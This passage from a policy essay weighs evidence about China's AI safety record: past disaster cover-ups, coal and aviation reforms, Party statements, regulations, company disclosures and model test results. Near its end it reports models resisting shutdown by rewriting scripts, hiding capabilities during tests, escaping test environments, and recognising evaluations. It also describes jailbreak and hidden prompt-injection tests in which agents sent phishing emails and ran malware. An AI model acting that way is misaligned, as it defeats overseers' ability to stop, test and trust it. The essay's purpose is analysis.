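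The biotechnology case supports the argument least. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly produced the first gene-edited babies. According to Drexel and Kelley, he won praise in China until outrage abroad made the government turn on him. He went to prison and has since returned to research. But because he worked in secret, his experiment is poor evidence of what the state wanted, and the government did change course under foreign criticism.

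The epidemics are much stronger evidence. Officials covered up SARS for about four months, starting in 2002. China then spent $850 million on public health mechanisms designed to prevent another cover-up, but they failed in Wuhan in December 2019. Beijing did not acknowledge until 20 January 2020 that the new coronavirus might spread between people, by which time seven million people had left the city. Officials hid the outbreak even though the government had money, a recent warning and an obvious interest in hearing about it early. An AI accident that spread through computer networks might leave the government less time to respond than the virus did.

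### From better safety to a bigger lead

In 2023 Drexel and Kelley wanted Washington to restrict the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China, promote global safety standards and watch Chinese laboratories for signs of trouble. They also told American companies to improve their own safety work. They did not conclude that America must race.

Drexel later drew a more hawkish conclusion. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel and Caleb Withers wrote of the "outsized likelihood" that an AI catastrophe would originate in China. In *Promethean Rivalry* (April 2025), Drexel judged that China's "deficient safety culture" was probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk, despite the government's regulations. He suggests that spreading American AI faster than China spreads its own may do more good than limited safety agreements, and urges Washington to extend its lead as far as possible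 while continuing discreet diplomacy on safety.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier article. If countries that are behind take more risks, a longer American lead should make China more reckless. Drexel could answer that a China short of chips will have weaker models, so its recklessness will do less harm. That is plausible, but then the policy works by limiting what China can build, and it may make China's safety culture worse.

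*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) lists Drexel and Kelley's article among the arms-race arguments that technologists use to discard long-established safety thresholds. This criticism is unfair to the article, in which Drexel and Kelley call for more safety work in America. It is a more reasonable criticism of *Promethean Rivalry*, which recommends that the United States talk less about risk when promoting its AI abroad.

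### Why the Chinese debate is quiet

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang describes the lack of public pressure in more detail. Wang cites a newer survey with a similar gap in optimism, 69% to 35%, but warns against taking the Chinese figure at face value. Under Xi Jinping, the government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists, so there is nobody to turn private worry into public pressure. When the law professor Lao Dongyan warned about surveillance and a national digital identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

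Outsiders often find problems that insiders miss or hide. American parents have sued over chatbots that they say contributed to their children's suicides. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could criticise the AI race in public, which would be much riskier for employees in China.

But the censored writing that Wang describes concerned surveillance, access to foreign AI tools and the quality of creative work. In censoring it, Beijing suppressed criticism of its power and strategy, which is different from suppressing warnings about a catastrophe. Wang notes that people can complain about scams and lost jobs. Censors would probably be less tolerant of a warning that blamed the government. Wang nevertheless considers some cooperation with Beijing necessary, and wants Americans to remember that not everyone in China shares the official position.

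Official promises are a poor substitute for public pressure. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, warned foreign scientists not to mistake Beijing's statements about safety for a commitment to it. Provincial governments ignored environmental rules for decades when the rules threatened growth, and the central government now wants AI to reach 70% of the economy and society within two years. Colville gave the example of a bike-sharing company that moved into self-driving cars in 2025. A co-founder called safety a priority that September, and soon afterwards one of the company's test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan. Colville also quoted an official commentary saying that a new AI safety framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

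Safety rules motivated by a desire for exports can still be useful, since foreign buyers may check whether companies follow them. At least some accidents also reach the public. Colville learned about the crash from Chinese news outlets, one of which quoted an industry insider who doubted that the company had enough road data to drive safely.

### Rules about what AI says

When American politicians say that regulation would let China win, AI safety campaigners often reply that China regulates AI more than America does. In ChinaTalk's *AI Competition*, Drexel objected that Beijing applies its laws flexibly and puts the CCP's interests above them. Daniel Remler of CNAS went further in *Red Lines* (2026), calling China's AI rules "an instrument of political control" and denying that they are about safety in the Western sense.

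Remler is largely right about the content rules, which require AI to reflect "socialist core values". But these rules are weak evidence about catastrophic risk in either direction. Censors look at what a chatbot will say about subjects such as Taiwan or Xi Jinping, while catastrophic risk depends on what it can do, such as help a novice make a pathogen or evade its operators. Colville easily tricked two censored Chinese chatbots into giving instructions for making weapons, but a government that censors chatbots may also care about pathogens.

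The rules could still help with safety. Developers must register public AI products and pass an assessment before release, and regulators could use that power to add tests for dangerous abilities. In June 2026, a scholar at a state think tank proposed something similar in the Chinese-language Global Times, a Party-owned newspaper. The scholar wanted regulators to move from reviewing content to authorising capabilities, with stricter thresholds for models that could help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The scholar also warned of an AI "Chernobyl moment", the same comparison that Drexel and Kelley had used against China. This was one person's proposal, and it focused much more on misuse than on AI acting by itself.

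### A party that fears losing control

Remler describes a party that tolerates no independent centre of power. Remler means this as a warning, but it is also the best reason to think Beijing would take loss of control seriously, because an AI that nobody could correct would itself be an independent centre of power. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for years after criticising financial regulators. Leaders who would not tolerate Ma's criticism would be unlikely to accept an AI that ignored them. Aschenbrenner also conceded that Beijing might stifle AI with regulation if it felt threatened.

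The Party could also act quickly on such a fear. Wang, who does not admire the system, says Beijing can move fast against products it considers harmful, such as chatbots that make their users emotionally dependent. It also stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it investigated Meta's purchase of the firm, and then blocked the deal. If it knew about a dangerous training run, such a government could halt it without waiting for a legislature or a court.

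That is a major condition, because officials who hide bad news from the public also hide it from their superiors. Beijing had strong reasons to want control of a new virus in December 2019, but even a party obsessed with control can overestimate how much it has.

The desire for control also competes with the desire for growth. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that the balance between the two has shifted since 2017 depending on how strong China thinks its technology and economy are. If leaders loosen control when they feel behind, a longer American lead could weaken the desire for control that might make them careful.

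### What Chinese scientists say at home

Kelley wondered whether Beijing's support for AI standards was "all for show", and Drexel thought Chinese writers on AI safety looked peripheral. In 2025 the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing that he suspected China had "no parallel conversation" about the risks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes Mahnken's remark and gives good evidence against it.

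Huang Tiejun, who chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 about machines surpassing the human brain. He co-wrote a paper on the security risks of AGI in 2021, and in 2023 he signed the letter asking for the six-month pause that Schmidt opposed. Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance as fast as capability. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of AI research in China, has said that if machines become more intelligent than people, "we will lose control over them".

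The scientists said most of this in Chinese, often to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted it abroad, so their concern is probably real and not meant to impress foreigners. Some may also like to appear farsighted, though, and Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security. Huang has since said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, and his academy has produced little safety research. More importantly, Colville objects that scientists can be sincere and still fail to influence their government.

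The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported a "significant shift" over the previous two years in how China's AI community discussed safety. Much of that shift came after Drexel and Kelley's article.

### Coal mines and airliners

Drexel and Kelley picked disasters, so a fairer test of their argument is to look for dangerous Chinese industries that became safe. Coal mining became much safer. In the 1990s about 6,000 Chinese miners died each year, according to The Conversation's *Turkey mine disaster*. In 2003 Wen Jiabao, soon to be prime minister, visited a mine and promised that safety was the Party's priority. As many miners died in the next three years as in the previous three, according to The Economist's *Mining safety* (2015). Deaths then fell to 931 in 2014, even though output had more than doubled.

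Wright (2021) concludes in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* that official Chinese figures on coal mining deaths, though open to suspicion, almost certainly reflect a remarkable improvement. Wright partly credits economic development and changes in the labour market, but considers the state's commitment central to how fast and how far deaths fell.

The system of political targets that Drexel and Kelley blame may even have helped make coal mines safer. Shi and Xi's *Race to Safety* found that coal-mine deaths in a city tend to rise and fall with deaths in other cities in the same province. One would expect this if officials, who are judged against one another by their superiors, roughly match their rivals' effort on safety.

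Aviation is a closer comparison, because it depends on people reporting small faults in a complex technology. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who is investigating the claim that AI accidents are most likely in China, told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that China has a remarkable safety record in both civil aviation and nuclear power. American aviation officials held China up as a model when helping India. Chinese aviation workers had been afraid to report mistakes. Ding's early interviews suggest that China punished people who failed to report them, whereas the United States protects people who report. International industry associations helped by comparing companies' safety records in private.

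A one-party state can learn from accidents, and it can get people to report them without a free press. But before Chinese officials fixed the mines, thousands of people were dying in them each year, and officials could judge one another by the death toll. They have no such number for an AI catastrophe that has not happened. Ding says that AI's risks are less tangible, and that severe loss of life has usually been the turning point for safety reform in other industries. Other countries have the same problem. The world's nuclear operators formed their joint safety association only after Chernobyl.

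## What China's government and AI companies have done about safety

Chinese leaders began talking about AI catastrophes before one had happened, but they have been much slower to make companies guard against one. The record since 2024 therefore looks quite different in official statements, in rules and in companies' test results.

### What the Party says

In July 2024 the CCP's leaders called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to plan economic and social policy. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called the statement potentially consequential but could not tell which risks the leaders had in mind (*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, 2024).

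The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so an official who promises AI *anquan* may be thinking of hackers or forbidden political content. Sheehan ruled out censorship in this case, because the leaders dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. They listed AI alongside food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, which suggests they meant large-scale threats to the public. However, an official explainer then mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, but not catastrophe. A later op-ed in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, called for research into keeping large models controllable, which is closer to the Western debate.

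Xi Jinping spoke about AI safety again at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, he wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to keep AI under control. He also wanted countries to encourage open-source AI and use AI throughout their economies.

That September, China dismissed the American warnings about extinction as "fearmongering", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). She wrote that Beijing was more immediately worried about people using AI to tear society apart. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely saw AI as powerful but governable.

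Two months later the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an article much closer to the American warnings, arguing that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. But some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and the article may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It also did not call for slowing down.

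It now seems that the idea of an AI catastrophe has reached the top of the Party. But the Qiushi article is still consistent with Aschenbrenner's prediction that Beijing would race harder once it took superintelligence seriously.

Chinese state media sometimes publish arguments for developing AI slowly. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Zeng argued that safety should be the top priority in work on superintelligence. The newspaper noted that his views were not necessarily its own.

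### An institute that represents China abroad

In 2024 Sheehan suggested judging whether the Party's concern was turning into policy by watching whether Beijing created or strengthened institutions for the safety of advanced AI, and whether regulators started to require the tests those institutions develop.

In February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the only person in China with a Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

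Yet the association does not test models itself, as the British and American institutes do. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main job was to speak for China abroad and that its exact relationship with the government was unclear. They thought its experts were genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government backed them mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions. Some members do run their own tests, which range from checking whether a model will embarrass China to checking whether it would help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

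The association may already be losing its role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, will replace it as China's main AI safety body. Xinhua says the new body's purpose is to help developing countries build, use and govern AI. That is worthwhile, but it would bring China no closer to having an institute that checks its own companies' most powerful models.

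### The framework and the rules

The most detailed official account of loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, writes under the guidance of China's internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown.

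In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the drafters warn that AI has begun to improve itself and that its progress could outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. They also list things that models have reportedly done already:

- Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and hid what they could do or had done.
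- Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

The last of these matches what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust. It wants experts to agree on principles for dealing with catastrophic risks, and its document includes an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

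AI safety researchers have the same worries. But in the same document, the committee calls innovation the "first priority" and asks regulators to be tolerant of new AI and leave room for mistakes. It also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips. The framework is guidance and a roadmap for standards that the committee may write later, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

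China has binding rules on AI but no general AI law, though the State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plan in 2023. In the meantime, regulators have written separate rules for particular products and relied on older data and cybersecurity laws, which Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls a "small-incision" approach. In 2026 they introduced or put into force rules on AI agents, companion chatbots, deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content, and began to put more effort into enforcement. The rules on agents come closest to addressing loss of control, while the others mostly protect consumers and police content.

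Official testing is also expanding, though much of it concerns ordinary faults. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities had started building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has a more relevant programme, which has run safety tests since April 2024. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the latest round will measure how much coding AI can do autonomously, an ability that matters for self-improvement. CAICT recruits companies through an industry alliance. This is useful, but much weaker than having a regulator who can keep a dangerous model off the market, which was the second half of Sheehan's test.

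Washington does not do much better by that standard. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the safety commitment the White House secured on 29 September 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others was also voluntary. The missing Chinese rules are therefore good evidence that Beijing has not put reducing catastrophic risk ahead of growth, but they do little to show that it is unusual in this.

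### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Whether China would keep a promise about AI is a separate question, and it has so far made few that anyone could check. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was close to the declaration NSCAI had recommended in 2021 and is just as hard to verify.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. Around the time of their May meeting, Scott Bessent said the two governments were discussing guardrails for the most powerful models. In September, after a three-day summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI and scheduled a session for November.

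Trump undercut this almost at once, telling reporters on 26 September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and should not cooperate with China on AI. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

In November, however, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to do "some joint guardrails". Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions, which is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. China's record of the meeting is short and, as jacquesthibs notes, adds little detail.

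Neither government has explained what the guardrails would require, which models they would cover or how either side would check on the other. The US-China hotline for AI incidents that Amodei welcomed would help in an emergency, but it would not limit either country's AI development. A hawk can fairly say that Beijing has given up nothing so far, but the same is true of Washington, and in September the American president publicly rejected cooperation. The hawks' prediction that China would break an AI agreement is untested, because no agreement yet has terms that China could break.

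### What Chinese companies publish

The hawks' best evidence comes from the companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (which now calls itself Z.AI), MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main findings:

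| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. Nine developers released about 95 models each, which must include many small models and minor variants that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The count also goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when the whole industry published less about safety. And it measures only what companies published, so it leaves out even thorough testing that they kept private.

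The 1.1% is harder to excuse. Of the 31 models with published results, 22 had none at launch. Results published after launch are of little use for an open-weight model, because people have already downloaded it and the developer cannot take it back.

In May 2024, developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, pledging to put safeguards on their models. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign. But that August, Sheehan observed that China's leading companies still published relatively little safety research, and that most Chinese safety research came from universities.

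In autumn 2026, Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, and this one included tests by outsiders. Leading American developers have published similar documents for years. Tencent's card is a small change compared with 813 releases without safety disclosures, but it means that a large Chinese developer saw some advantage in being open. Its competitors may now have to explain why they are not.

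The three most careful American AI companies appear to be well ahead of their Chinese rivals on safety, but the rest of the American industry does not. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks outside experts to grade leading developers for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu, DeepSeek and two other American companies, Meta and xAI, received a D, and Alibaba received a D−. No company scored above a D on preparing to control AI that surpasses people. The grades predate Tencent's card.

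### How Chinese models perform in tests

Direct tests are better evidence of a model's safety than how much its developer publishes. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. In one test, its staff sent the models openly malicious requests with a common "jailbreak", a trick for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

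In another test, the staff hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would come across while working for a user. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to obey the hidden instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

These large differences count against the idea that Chinese developers are just as careful but more private about it. However, they concern misuse and hijacking, and a model that is easy to trick would not necessarily resist its operators. The models are also more than a year old. The American government has a commercial reason to publicise a Chinese product's faults, but the size of the gap makes that objection weaker.

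Tests of newer Chinese models may be harder to interpret. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that within a few months, newer Chinese models went from almost never recognising a safety test to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, a good score is much weaker evidence of safety. TC260 had warned of this problem, which affects developers in both countries.

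China's preference for open-weight models creates a further difficulty. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, uses them to illustrate the limits of relying on developers' own safeguards. An American company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it for every user at once. TC260 concedes that people can strip the safeguards out of an open model and that nobody can then repair every copy, yet Xi's policy is to encourage open models. The Chinese government has chosen the economic benefit despite a danger it has described in print. The committee does make one fair point in reply, that outsiders find it hard to audit a closed model's safeguards.

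### Is China racing to AGI?

China's government and its AI companies seem to have different aims, though Jacob Helberg's statement that China is racing towards AGI treats them as one. Much of what Beijing does fits Kyle Chan's view that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. Scott Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* describes Beijing's drive to spread AI across the country as a vast live experiment from which other governments could learn. A government that cared only about reaching AGI first would have less reason to work so hard to get today's AI into ordinary workplaces.

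Chinese laboratories are more ambitious. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs, who collected these remarks, has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If that is right, it is worrying for reasons that have little to do with communism, because the companies are working on a process that could start an intelligence explosion while expecting a much milder result.

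Helberg's sentence is roughly true of some Chinese companies and unproven for the Chinese state. That distinction could disappear quickly. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, met its founder within weeks, and Xi has pushed for China to make every part of the technology itself. Sheehan also notes that Chinese policy advisers often say that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Leaders who believe this would probably back AGI if they became convinced that it was close and that America would get there first. The government could also be hiding an AGI project, as Kuiken feared, though a very large one would be difficult to hide.

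This evidence doesn't show whether China would keep going if the United States slowed down, because companies like Zhipu may only be trying to keep up. How Beijing treats its own companies may be more revealing. It can halt a training run, and the Party's own journal has now described why it might want to. If Zhipu builds a model that trains itself, Chinese regulators will have to decide whether to let it run.
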